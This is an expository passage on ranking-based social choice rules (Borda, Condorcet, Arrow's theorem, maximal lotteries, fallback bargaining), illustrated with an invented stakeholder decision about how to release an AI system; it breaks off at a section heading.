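# Combining Stakeholder Preferences with Rankings Instead of Utilities

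## What rankings record and what they leave out

A ranking-only rule, which economists also call an ordinal rule, turns several people's orderings of the same options into one group decision, using only those orderings. Elections with ranked ballots are a familiar example. Such rules belong to social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and credits its modern form largely to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. A ranking-only rule cannot use strength of preference, or how much someone prefers one option to another. Theorists disagree about how serious that loss is and whether anyone could supply the missing information.

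### A release decision

In an invented example, four stakeholders must choose how a developer releases a new AI system: the developer, the system's users, a regulator, and an affected group who bear the system's side effects without using it. Full release (F) lets anyone use the system at once, staged release (S) widens access step by step, licensed-only release (L) limits access to approved organisations, and withholding (W) keeps the system in the laboratory. The stakeholders' preferences are as follows.

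| Stakeholder | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | F | S | L | W |
| Users | S | F | L | W |
| Regulator | L | S | W | F |
| Affected group | W | L | S | F |

Each row is a ranking. It is complete, because for any two options the stakeholder either prefers one or is indifferent between them, though nobody here is indifferent. It is also transitive, so a developer who prefers F to S and S to L also prefers F to L. The four rows together form a profile, the list of every stakeholder's ranking.

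This table would be the same whether the developer prefers F to S because a delay would cost a few weeks of revenue or because it would mean bankruptcy. It would also be the same whether F is slightly worse than S for the affected group or ruinous.

### Numbers that stand only for an order

We can number the developer's options 4, 3, 2 and 1, from F down to W, so that of any two options, the preferred one gets the higher number. Economists call any assignment with this property an ordinal utility function. The numbers 100, 99, 2 and 1 would work equally well, as would 16, 9, 4 and 1. In general, if u is an ordinal utility function and φ is strictly increasing, meaning that φ(s) < φ(t) whenever s < t, then φ(u(x)) > φ(u(y)) exactly when u(x) > u(y), so the new numbers keep the options in the same order.

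The converse also holds. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d’Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) proposes writing two assignments that yield the same ranking in adjacent columns, with one row per option. Of any two options, the one with the larger number in the left column also has the larger number in the right column, so some increasing function maps one column to the other. The ranking is what all these assignments have in common. If a rule's result changes when 4, 3, 2, 1 is replaced by 16, 9, 4, 1, the rule therefore depends on information that the ranking does not contain.

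A cardinal utility function contains more information than a ranking because the sizes of the differences between utilities matter. With utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the step from S up to F equals the step from W up to L, but with 16, 9, 4 and 1, those steps are 7 and 3. If utility is cardinal, these are different preferences, and only a change of unit and zero point leaves preferences the same. Such a change has the form u* = au + b with a greater than zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It multiplies every difference by a, so the ratios between differences stay the same.

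Can anyone observe such differences? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to do it with lotteries, that is, probability distributions over outcomes, and Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sets out the algebra. Offer the developer a choice between two coin tosses, one of which ends in F or W and the other in S or L. If the developer maximises expected utility and picks the first toss, then

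½u(F) + ½u(W) > ½u(S) + ½u(L),

and rearranging gives u(F) − u(S) > u(L) − u(W). The step from S to F is the larger one, and a choice has revealed it. Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls objected that numbers found in this way express people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Even without that objection, the method yields only the developer's differences on the developer's own scale. No coin toss sets the developer's unit against the affected group's.

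### What a group rule may compare

Sen's 1970 extension of Arrow's framework makes it possible to state exactly what information a rule uses. Each stakeholder i has a list of numbers, u_i, and the rule takes all the lists as input. The theorist decides which changes to the numbers count as relabelling, like a switch from kilograms to grams, and requires the group decision to stay the same under every such change. The more changes count as relabelling, the less information the rule can use.

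Made-up utilities for two of the stakeholders illustrate how this distinguishes two decision rules. The utilitarian rule chooses the option with the largest total utility, while the other chooses the option that gives the worse-off stakeholder the highest utility.

| Numbers | Developer (F, S, L, W) | Affected group (F, S, L, W) | Largest total | Highest minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 8, 6, 5 | 0, 2, 3, 4 | S | W |
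| Everyone's numbers squared | 81, 64, 36, 25 | 0, 4, 9, 16 | F | W |
| 10 added for the affected group only | 9, 8, 6, 5 | 10, 12, 13, 14 | S | F |

Both stakeholders have the same ranking in every line.

Arrow started from rankings, with no comparison between people. In that setting, each stakeholder's numbers can be relabelled by a separate increasing function, u_i* = φ_i(u_i), and the decision must stay the same under every such relabelling. The three lines of the table then contain the same information, but each method's decision changes between lines, so neither method is admissible. Arrow proved that no rule using only this information can satisfy a short list of conditions that seem modest.

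If welfare levels are comparable, we can say that the affected group under F is worse off than the developer under W. All stakeholders share one ordered scale, and a relabelling preserves its comparisons only if it applies the same increasing function to everybody, u_i* = φ(u_i). Squaring all the numbers preserves them, but adding 10 for one party lifts that party above the other. The option with the highest minimum stays the same under any relabelling that preserves the comparisons, while the option with the largest total can change.

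Being able to compare levels across stakeholders adds a great deal of information. D'Aspremont and Gevers give formulas for the number of distinct cases when nobody is indifferent. With four options and four stakeholders, there are 24⁴, or 331,776, profiles of separate rankings. A single ordering of all sixteen combinations of stakeholder and option can take 16! forms, about 21 trillion. D'Aspremont and Gevers liken separate rankings to disconnected contour maps that show only which way is uphill, and comparable levels to maps whose contours join up.

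If differences are comparable, we can also say, for example, that the affected group loses more than the developer gains when F replaces L. The permitted changes are u_i* = au_i + b_i, where the unit a is the same for everyone and the zero point b_i may vary between stakeholders. These changes include adding 10 for the affected group but not squaring, so the largest total passes and the highest minimum fails. Utilitarianism therefore doesn't need a common zero, as Harsanyi notes. If both a and b are the same for everyone, levels and differences are both comparable and both methods pass.

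The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists a more modest possibility, in which only the zero line has a shared meaning, such as the line between being harmed and being helped. Each stakeholder's numbers can then stretch or shrink separately, as long as zero stays fixed. That is enough for a rule that counts how many people fall below the line.

Harsanyi points out that someone who thinks utility is merely ordinal can still accept that utility levels are comparable between people, but not that utility differences are. If differences in the developer's utility can be compared with differences in the affected group's, then any two differences in the developer's utility can be compared with each other through the group's, which makes the developer's utility cardinal.

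When utilities can't be compared between people, many rules can do no more with cardinal utilities than with rankings, even though cardinal utilities record the strength of each person's preferences. Suppose a rule compares any two options using only the stakeholders' utilities for those two. Each stakeholder then supplies just two numbers, and any increasing relabelling of two numbers can be matched by a change of unit and zero. For example, squaring turns the developer's 9 and 8 into 81 and 64, but so does the formula 17u − 72, which changes only the unit and the zero. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, use this argument to prove that if such a rule is unaffected by separate changes to each stakeholder's unit and zero, it is also unaffected by any separate increasing relabelling, and so uses only each stakeholder's ranking.

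Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, denies that these requirements follow from how well anyone can measure welfare. Doubling everyone's numbers might represent a smaller unit or a world in which everyone is really twice as well off, and Sen's framework cannot distinguish the two. A person could also believe that welfare is comparable but that the comparisons are morally irrelevant, and so accept Arrow's requirement without sharing his doubts. Nebel seems right, because an invariance condition limits what a rule may depend on and leaves open what there is to know about the people concerned.

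### Why groups settle for rankings

The simplest reason to use rankings is that they are easier to collect than utilities. A regulator can probably rank four release plans in an afternoon, but would have to invent a unit before saying how many times worse F is than W. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about elections, where organisers often cannot get more than a ranking from voters.

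Watching what people do doesn't supply the missing scale either. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, cites the economist William Stanley Jevons, who supposed that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another. If the ratio were the same for every pleasure and pain, nobody could ever discover it. In the release example, multiplying all of the affected group's utilities by 1,000 would change none of its choices, including those between lotteries, because both sides of each comparison would be multiplied by the same factor. List then allows for far richer evidence than anyone is likely to have, such as facial expressions, heartbeat and neural activity, and concludes that it would still not settle the comparison. Two people with identical readings might have identical feelings, or one might feel everything a thousand times more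 intensely.

The British economist Lionel Robbins had already concluded in 1932 that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." Arrow built this view into his framework and wrote that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". Robbins may have thought the question mattered less than his readers did. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), a reprinted comment from a later exchange with the economist Roy Harrod, he described the practical implications of their disagreement as very slender.

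### The reply from Sen and Harsanyi

According to the press release for Sen's 1998 Nobel Prize, the refusal to compare people had kept theorists from saying anything worthwhile about inequality. The invented profile lacks such comparisons too. The affected group and the regulator both rank F last, but the four rows don't show which of them would be worse off under F, or whether either would be badly off at all.

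Sen objected to relying on rankings alone in some settings but not others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rankings alone are easier to defend in a voting method than when a planner wants to order outcomes by how good they are for society. For the planner's task, Sen thought it justifiable, and perhaps necessary, to use more information. If the four stakeholders are voting, their rankings may be the only information available. But a public body deciding for them will usually know something about incomes, injuries and access to services, and a rule that uses only rankings would require it to ignore that. Using some of this information does not require comparing people's mental states. List remarks that comparing two people's incomes, or the health care available to them, is conceptually unproblematic, though incomes may not be what matters morally.

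Harsanyi defended comparing utilities themselves. In his example, he has a ticket to a Mozart concert that he cannot use, and he wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. To choose the friend, he must compare differences in utility, as people constantly do when they decide whom to help. He explained how people make these comparisons using what he called an extended utility function. Person i's utility is V(A_i, R_i), where A_i is the resources i has in some situation, R_i is the features of i's make-up, upbringing and experience that shape i's tastes, and V expresses psychological laws that are the same for everyone. If everyone had the same tastes, each person could infer another's utility from their own case. R_i corrects for differences in taste.

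Harsanyi admitted that nobody knows V well. People rely on rough personal estimates of it and will make significant errors, especially about those whose culture and social background are far from their own. He allowed that the method may fail completely in some cases, such as judging whether admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoy it or only believe they do. Such judgments can easily be mistaken, but that does not make them meaningless.

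That last step is a good answer to Arrow's claim of meaninglessness, but a weaker one to Jevons, who worried that no evidence could ever expose the error. Harsanyi's V assumes that people with the same resources and the same make-up have the same utility, which is just what Jevons's thousandfold difference calls into question. List takes a position between the two. He grants that evidence alone does not fix comparisons of utility, but he draws a parallel with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that all the evidence about a foreign speaker's behaviour is compatible with rival translations of the same sentence, so a word uttered at the sight of a rabbit might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Translators settle what the evidence leaves open by following long-standing convention. List suggests that people can settle comparisons of utility by giving certain states of affairs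 a fixed normative significance, or by positing a fixed link between utility and something observable. In the release case, a regulator could stipulate that a given injury counts equally whoever suffers it. This would make comparison possible, but it would rest on a value judgment that the other stakeholders may dispute.

A rule that uses only rankings still makes some comparisons between stakeholders. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) examines Borda's method, which scores an option by counting the options each stakeholder ranks below it and adding up the counts. The method does not require stakeholders' welfare to be comparable, but it gives one place in the developer's ranking the same weight as one place in the affected group's, whatever those places mean to either of them.

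### Three places to take a quantile

Some rules need only an order because they use a quantile, the value at a chosen position in an ordered list, instead of an average. The quantile level, τ (tau), gives that position as a number between 0 and 1. The minimum is at 0, the median is at one half, and a low level picks out bad results. Relabelling the values without changing their order relabels the quantile in the same way. For example, the median of 2, 3 and 9 is 3, and after squaring the values it is 9, the square of 3. This doesn't hold for the mean, which is about 4.7 before squaring and about 31.3 afterwards, while the square of 4.7 is only about 22.

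The release decision has three different lists from which to take a quantile, and they require different information. Within one stakeholder's ranking, the list is the options themselves. A level of one half divides the regulator's L and S from W and F, and the rule needs only the regulator's ranking. Across stakeholders, the list is the four parties' welfare under a single option, ordered from worst-off to best-off, which makes sense only if their welfare levels are comparable. Over chance, the list is the outcomes one option might bring for one stakeholder, ordered from worst to best, and the quantile is the outcome at which the accumulated probability reaches τ.

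## Rules based on positions and pairwise majorities

The oldest ranking-only rules, Borda's and Condorcet's, don't use quantiles. Borda's rule adds up each option's positions in people's rankings. Condorcet's rule compares every pair of options to find which one more people prefer. The two rules nearly agree on the release decision. They diverge when somebody adds an option or when majorities contradict one another, and Arrow's theorem explains why a group ranking can't avoid both problems unless one person dictates it.

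### Adding up places

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option a stakeholder ranks below it, so with four options the scores run from 3 for first place to 0 for last. Staged release (S) gets 2 points from the developer, 3 from the users, 2 from the regulator and 1 from the affected group, for a total of 8. Licensed-only release (L) gets 7, full release (F) 5 and withholding (W) 4, so S wins.

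Other scoring rules assign different points to the places. Plurality rule counts only first places, so all four options tie with one each. Antiplurality rule picks the option with the fewest last places, and S and L tie because nobody ranks either last. If first place earns 1 point, second place a, third place b and last place 0, then S scores 1 + 2a + b and L scores 1 + a + 2b, so S leads by a − b. Any scoring rule that values second place above third therefore chooses S, and the result does not depend on Borda's equal steps.

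In many other profiles they do affect the result, and Borda had to justify them. Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) quote his reason in *Interpreting the Will of the People*: if a voter ranks A over B over C, nothing in the ranking suggests that B is closer to A than to C, or the reverse. This argument depends on our having no other information about where B lies between A and C, so it no longer holds once we have some.

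Borda favours options that most people find acceptable over options that some people love and others hate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports the usual complaint that the rule favours the bland over the distinctive. The rule matters in that paper because the reward models used to train language models behave much like it. S is a fairly good example of a compromise, since only the users rank it first.

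### Counting majorities

There is a strong case for majority rule when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The rule must accept any combination of votes, treat all voters alike and treat both options alike. Finally, a voter's switch toward an option must never hurt that option, and must be enough to break a tie in its favor.

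Condorcet's approach extends this to longer lists by holding a majority vote on every pair of options. Each cell below gives the number of stakeholders who prefer the option on the left to the option at the top.

| | F | S | L | W | Row total | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| S | 3 | – | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| L | 2 | 2 | – | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 4 | 0 |

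The row totals are the Borda scores, so Borda's rule uses the same pairwise votes as Condorcet's. But it adds them up, so a large win against a weak option can make up for a narrow loss to a strong one.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats or ties with every other option. S and L are both Condorcet winners by this definition, because they tie 2–2 with each other and neither loses to any other option. Many authors require outright wins, in which case there is no Condorcet winner here. Copeland's rule can still choose an option in such cases, because it ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. S wins two contests and L wins one, so Copeland's rule chooses S.

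Maximal lotteries preserve more of the tie. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) traces this rule to work by Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. To compare two lotteries p and q, draw one option from each and pick a stakeholder at random. The group prefers p if that stakeholder is more likely to prefer the option from p than the option from q. A lottery is maximal if the group prefers no other lottery to it, and testing it against each single option is enough to establish this.

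Let a lottery choose F, S, L and W with probabilities f, s, l and w. S beats both F and W by two votes and ties with L, so the lottery's expected margin against S is −2f − 2w. That is negative unless f and w are both zero. A mixture of S and L ties with both S and L, beats W by two votes, and has an expected margin of 2s votes against F. Every such mixture is therefore maximal, including choosing S or L with certainty. The rule excludes F and W but does not choose between S and L.

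### When majorities form a cycle

Suppose three stakeholders rank the options other than S in the orders F, L, W; L, W, F; and W, F, L. Two of the three prefer F to L, two prefer L to W, and two prefer W to F. Each ranking is transitive, but the majority preference is cyclic, so whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another. Condorcet discovered such cycles.

Borda gives each option 3 points and Copeland's rule gives each one win, so both declare a three-way tie. The only maximal lottery gives each option a probability of one third. Suppose a maximal lottery gives L, F and W probabilities l, f and w. Against L, it gains f and loses w, so f must be at least w. Against F, it gains w and loses l, so w must be at least l. Against W, it gains l and loses f, so l must be at least f. All three probabilities must therefore be equal.

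One would expect a symmetrical profile to produce an equal lottery. Brandl and Brandt also work through a lopsided case, in which 100 delegates choose among budget proposals A, B, C and D. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, C beats A by 10, and D is too weak to matter. The only maximal lottery gives A and B a probability of one sixth each and C two thirds. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C benefits from A's large win over B.

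### Arrow's theorem

Arrow wanted a rule that turns any profile into a group ranking that is complete and transitive, like each stakeholder's own. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) restates the four conditions Arrow set for such a rule. Unrestricted domain means the rule must work whatever rankings people have. The Pareto principle requires the group to prefer X to Y if every stakeholder does. Nondictatorship forbids a stakeholder whose strict preferences always become the group's. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group's ranking of X and Y to depend only on how each stakeholder ranks X against Y, not on where anyone places a third option. Arrow proved that with at least two people and three options, no such rule satisfies all four conditions.

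Most rules break independence, but it is worth wanting because it rules out spoilers. In an example that Maskin bases on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump. Trump wins under plurality rule, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to the bottom of their rankings, Kasich would win with 60% of first places, even though nobody would have changed their mind about Kasich and Trump.

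The proof shows that smaller and smaller groups can decide the ranking. Suppose the rule ranks F above W when every stakeholder in some group G prefers F to W and everyone else prefers W to F. By independence, it does so in every profile with those preferences between F and W. Now let the members of G rank F over W over L, and let everyone else rank W above both F and L, in either order. The rule ranks F above W because of G's power and W above L by the Pareto principle, so by transitivity it ranks F above L. The people outside G could rank F and L either way, so G alone determines that F goes above L. Similar steps, with a new option at the top or bottom, extend G's power to every pair of options, and a group with this power is called decisive.

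Next, we split a decisive group into two parts. The first part has the ranking F, L, W, the second has L, W, F, and anyone outside the group has W, F, L. These are the three rankings of the cycle. Everyone in the decisive group prefers L to W, so the rule must place L above W. If it also places F above W, the first part has prevailed against everyone else on that pair and is therefore decisive. Otherwise, W is at least level with F, so L is above F. The second part has then prevailed against everyone else on L and F, so it is decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive. The Pareto principle makes all the stakeholders together decisive, so with four of them, halving the decisive group twice leaves a single decisive stakeholder, who is a dictator.

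Both steps use transitivity to extend a result from one pair to the next, and independence to extend it to other profiles. Pairwise majority satisfies independence but does not always produce a transitive ranking, as the cycle shows. Borda always does, but it violates independence.

### A near-duplicate changes the winner

Borda's violation is easy to exploit. Suppose someone adds a fifth option, L′, which differs only trivially from licensed-only release (L), perhaps in its application form, and every stakeholder ranks it just below L. First place now earns 4 points. The table also shows the case where everyone ranks L′ last, which is how Maskin represents an option that isn't really in the running.

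| Option | Four options | L′ last for everyone | L′ just below L for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| L | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| F | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| W | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| L′ | – | 0 | 7 |

Borda now chooses L, by 11 points to 10. Nobody has reordered the original four options, so the pairwise results among them are unchanged: S and L tie 2–2, S beats F and W 3–1, L beats W 3–1, and F ties with L and with W. The last two columns show the violation of independence directly, because they contain the same five options and differ only in the position of L′. L ranks above L′ in all four rankings, so it keeps its 11 points. S loses 2 points because the regulator and the affected group, who prefer L to S, now place L′ above S as well.

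Condorcet objected to this feature in 1788. According to Ambuehl and Bernheim, he complained that Borda's rule confuses votes comparing Peter and Paul with votes comparing either of them to Jack.

Copeland's rule is also vulnerable to near-duplicates. L gains a win over L′ while S only ties with it, so S and L now have two wins each, and another near-duplicate below L′ would make L the sole winner. The maximal lotteries are still the mixtures of S and L. L′ gets no probability because L beats it 4–0, and adding it does not change the result between L and S. This illustrates a general property called composition consistency, which Brandl and Brandt describe as preventing anyone from manipulating the choice by adding proposals very similar to existing ones.

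### Weakening independence

Maskin thinks Arrow's independence condition is too strong, because it prevents a rule from using what a ranking reveals about strength of preference. Suppose 45% of voters rank x over z over y and 55% rank y over x over z. With 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, Borda gives x 245 points and y 210 per hundred voters, so x wins. If the 45% move z to the bottom, x still has 245 but y rises to 255 and wins. This violates independence, because nobody has changed their ranking of x and y. But z was never a spoiler, since nobody ranked it first, and Maskin argues that its position between x and y was a sign that the gap between those two was large for the 45%.

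His argument assumes only that an outsider has no idea which option has which utility. Suppose a voter's three utilities are 10, 6 and 1. Then x and y differ by 9 if z lies between them, by 4 if z lies below both, and by 5 if z lies above both. The highest and lowest of any three utilities are the furthest apart, so the expected gap between x and y is larger when z lies between them.

Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. If each stakeholder ranks x and y in the same order in two profiles, with the same number of options between them in both, the group's ranking of x and y must also be the same in both. This still excludes plurality rule, because Rubio's supporters never place him between Kasich and Trump. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies this condition together with unrestricted domain, equal treatment of people and of options, positive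 responsiveness and a mild consistency requirement. Consistency here means that if separate populations arrive at the same strict ranking, its top option must also come top when the populations are combined.

The proof assumes a continuum of voters, which doesn't describe a group of four stakeholders well. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by requiring that small changes in preferences not affect the group ranking too much. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, uses even weaker assumptions when there are four or more options. If a rule accepts every profile, treats people alike, treats options alike and meets the weaker condition, it must be Borda, reversed Borda, or a rule that always declares a tie. Adding the Pareto principle leaves only Borda.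 With three options, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, finds that other rules also qualify, some of them far from Borda.

This makes the weaker condition harder to accept than it first appears. In the release decision, anyone who adopts it along with equal treatment and the Pareto principle has to use Borda, and therefore has to accept that L′ changes the winner. The condition allows this because L′ comes between L and S in two of the rankings. It prevents an option from taking support from its twin, but L′ gives its twin extra points.

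The argument from strength of preference also fails here. We know that L′ is almost identical to L, so its position between L and S is not evidence of how far apart L and S are. Maskin replies to a similar worry by assuming that a society picks its rule before it knows which options will arise, when none of them stands out. This assumption is reasonable for a constitution, but less so for a meeting where the person who drafts the options already knows the rule.

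### Restricting preferences

Another approach is to give up unrestricted domain. The release options can be ordered from most open to most closed as F, S, L, W. Each stakeholder has a favourite on this line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Such preferences are single-peaked, and they never produce a majority cycle. If the number of stakeholders is odd, the middle favourite beats every other option. Here the favourites are F, S, L and W, so S and L tie because they are both in the middle. A second regulator with single-peaked preferences who also favoured L would break the tie in favour of L.

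The rankings that produce the cycle of F, L and W cannot be single-peaked on any line. If they were, the middle option would be nobody's last choice, but each of the three is last for somebody.

The restriction is fragile because it depends on who takes part. Suppose a fifth stakeholder joins the original four and thinks that either nobody or everybody should have the system, ranking the options W, F, S, L. S then beats every other option 3–2, but the other three form a cycle in which F beats L, L beats W and W beats F, also by 3–2. The group therefore has a winner but no ranking to fall back on if S proves impossible. Brandl and Brandt quote a survey by Michel Le Breton and John Weymark, which concludes that restrictions natural in economics avoid Arrow's result only if the options lie on one dimension and preferences are single-peaked.

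Restrictions like this help Borda less than they help majority rule. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) considers a related form of independence, which requires that removing losing options not change the winner. Borda cannot satisfy it if three different options each come first in some permitted ranking. In the release decision, all four options come first in some ranking, and removing L′ from the longer list changes the winner from L back to S.

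### Choosing by lottery

Dropping transitivity achieves little on its own, though it has some appeal because a group may only need to choose an option, not rank them all. The additional rules it allows tend to give some people a veto or another milder form of dictatorial power. Brandl and Brandt quote Sen's verdict that arbitrary power "lingers in one form or another" as long as the group's preferences must avoid cycles.

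Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and also let the group choose lotteries. They keep the Pareto principle and independence, and they require equal treatment of people, which is stronger than nondictatorship. Exactly one rule meets these conditions, and its best outcomes are the maximal lotteries. The group's preferences among single options can still form a cycle, but by von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games, there is always a lottery to which the group prefers no other. In the budget example, no single proposal is stable, but the lottery with probabilities of one sixth, one sixth and two thirds is. Withdrawing D would not change that lottery.

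The delegates can divide a budget in those proportions, so they don't need to draw an option at random. A release decision is harder to divide, so the stakeholders would have to accept a random draw.

They would also need unusual attitudes to risk. Brandl and Brandt prove that their result requires each person to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to yield the option they rank higher, so a person's ranking of the options determines all their preferences between lotteries. The affected group, which ranks the options W, L, S, F, would have to be indifferent between S for certain and a coin toss between W and F, because the toss is as likely to turn out better than S as worse. That may be acceptable if F is only slightly worse than S, but it is absurd if F is ruinous. If people maximise expected utility instead, rules of this kind exist only when each person sorts the options into two classes,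 good and bad, and the rule is then approval voting, which picks the option that the most people call good. Lotteries thus avoid Arrow's result on the assumption that strength of preference plays no part in how people view risk.

### Does the escape require interpersonal comparisons?

Social choice can avoid dictatorship without comparing people's welfare. Borda does so, and the only one of Arrow's conditions it gives up is independence. Sen and the early Arrow blamed Arrow's impossibility result on the ban on interpersonal comparisons of welfare. By the 1970s, according to Baccelli, theorists were repeating the motto that social choice must either compare people's welfare or be dictatorial, which is false if taken literally.

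A group can also keep independence without a common scale if each stakeholder's welfare is always positive and has a true zero, as weight does. It can then rank options by multiplying the stakeholders' welfare numbers together. Changing one stakeholder's unit multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, and comparing two options requires only the numbers for those two. Baccelli calls results of this kind under-appreciated. They require far more information than rankings provide, because a ranking has no zero and no ratios.

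Baccelli concludes that every escape compares something across people, either their welfare or other facts about them, such as the places in their rankings. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had thought a similar claim might not be very profound, since even picking a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli answers that the claim explains why relaxing independence helps, because the supposedly irrelevant options make the comparison possible. The effect of adding L′ supports his answer. The regulator originally ranked L one place above S, and adding L′ between them widened the gap to two places. The developer ranked S above L and put L′ below both, so that gap stayed at one place. The regulator's preference for L over S then counted for twice as much as the developer's opposite preference, though neither had changed. Maximal lotteries resist this, but they still count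 everyone's preference between two options as one vote, whatever is at stake for each person.

### How people combine other people's rankings

Ambuehl and Bernheim asked which of these rules people follow when deciding for others. In January 2021, 405 students in Zurich each made decisions on behalf of groups of five. In the main part, the groups were online workers who had ranked five tasks, such as labelling images or transcribing audio. The options were different ways of dividing the tasks among the workers, and Ambuehl and Bernheim inferred each worker's ranking of the options from their ranking of the tasks. The students saw how the workers ranked the options, but abstract symbols replaced the options themselves, so nobody could favour an option on its merits. For one student in four, one of the cases involved a real group, but the student did not know which case it was.

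The analysis mainly uses 17 profiles with three options each, chosen because different rules give different answers on them. In one profile, three workers ranked the options C, B, A and two ranked them A, B, C. A majority put C first, yet 61% of the students chose B, which was everyone's second choice. When the split was four to one, 29% still chose B. A scoring rule can give 1 point for first place, s points for second and 0 for third. Such a rule chooses B in the three-to-two split if s is above 0.6, and in the four-to-one split if s is above 0.8.

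Ambuehl and Bernheim matched each student's choices to the closest of 22 rules. About 62% of students followed scoring rules with s above one half, which put more weight on sparing people their last choice than on giving them their first. The most common individual rules were Borda and rules close to antiplurality, which together accounted for 30 to 40% of students. Fewer than 5% followed Condorcet, and about 1% or fewer followed plurality rule. The fit was close, with 42% of students matching their assigned rule in all 17 profiles. A retitled revision, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021), describes the pattern as contrary to majoritarian principles.

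Students gave modestly less weight to compromise when deciding which Swiss political party should receive a donation. Samples of 805 Americans and 712 Swedes, who allocated money among charities, behaved much like the students and like each other.

The students also violated independence on a large scale. In one profile, three workers ranked B over A over C, one ranked A over B over C, and one ranked A over C over B. Almost nobody chose C, and 63% chose A over B, although a majority of the workers preferred B to A. When C was no longer available but still appeared in the rankings, 57% chose A, which was not a statistically significant change. When C was also removed from the rankings, leaving three votes for B and two for A, more than 99% chose B. The students seem to have taken one worker's ranking of B below the unpopular C as a sign that the worker strongly disliked B, much as Maskin recommends.

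Further evidence suggests that guesses about strength of preference were only part of the explanation, and that people also care about places in a ranking for their own sake. Students who guessed that workers would demand nearly the same pay for their second choice as for their first tended to give second place more points, though this link was not statistically significant in the work decisions alone. The rules students followed for work and for political donations were clearly correlated, even though their guesses about strength of preference in the two settings had no detectable relation.

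These results describe what people find reasonable when they have only rankings, and they are evidence against the idea that ordinary opinion favours majority rule. They give weaker support for using Borda on a list like the one with L′. The students saw only symbols for the options, so they could not have known whether C closely resembled A or B, and it was sensible to guess that C's position was informative. Someone who could see that two of the options were nearly identical would have no reason to guess this.

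## Quantiles taken within each stakeholder's ranking of the options

Under Borda's rule, a high place in one ranking can make up for a low place in another. A group that wants to spare every member a very bad result can instead choose an option that isn't far down anyone's ranking, with the cut-off set at a quantile of each stakeholder's own list. In the release decision, such rules favour staged release (S) or licensed-only release (L). Which one they favour depends on how many stakeholders must accept the result and on how finely the list is divided.

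### Descending the rankings together

In *Fallback Bargaining*, Brams and Kilgour describe a procedure in which each stakeholder starts by listing only their first choice. If no option is on every list, they all add their second choices, then their third, and so on until some option is. The table shows how many lists contain each option at each depth.

| Depth | F | S | L | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
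| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

S and L both reach all four stakeholders at depth 3, so they tie. Fallback bargaining always picks an option whose worst place in any ranking is as high as possible, and for S and L that place is third. De Clippel and Eliaz (2009) list "the Rawlsian arbitration rule" among its other names. The rule protects the stakeholder who ranks the chosen option lowest, but that stakeholder may not be the one with the lowest welfare.

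The Bucklin rule stops moving down the rankings as soon as a majority accepts some option. Three of the four stakeholders accept S at depth 2, before any other option has that many, so S wins outright. *Compromise Rules Revisited* (Merlin, Özkal Sanver and Sanver, 2018) reports that a handful of US states used versions of the rule in the first half of the twentieth century. The paper places both rules in one family, whose members differ in the number of supporters, q, that an option needs.

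The number of supporters required can change which option wins. In one of their examples, four voters rank the options a, b, c, d; three rank them b, c, d, a; two rank them c, d, a, b; and one ranks them d, a, b, c. If four supporters are needed, a wins at depth 1. If seven are needed, b wins at depth 2, and if nine are needed, c wins at depth 3. If all ten are needed, no option qualifies until depth 4, where all four tie because every option is on every voter's list.

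A counting argument limits how far down the rankings a group must go to find an option with q supporters. At depth r, n stakeholders fill nr places, so some option must have at least q supporters if nr is larger than m(q − 1), where m is the number of options. With four stakeholders and four options, three supporters are certain by depth 3, but all four are certain only at depth 4. When each option is last for somebody, as in the cycle of F, L and W, no option has everyone's support until the final depth, where they all do, so fallback bargaining gives no guidance. Both rules also treat third place in the developer's ranking as equivalent to third place in the affected group's, a kind of comparison Baccelli also found in Borda's method.

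### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

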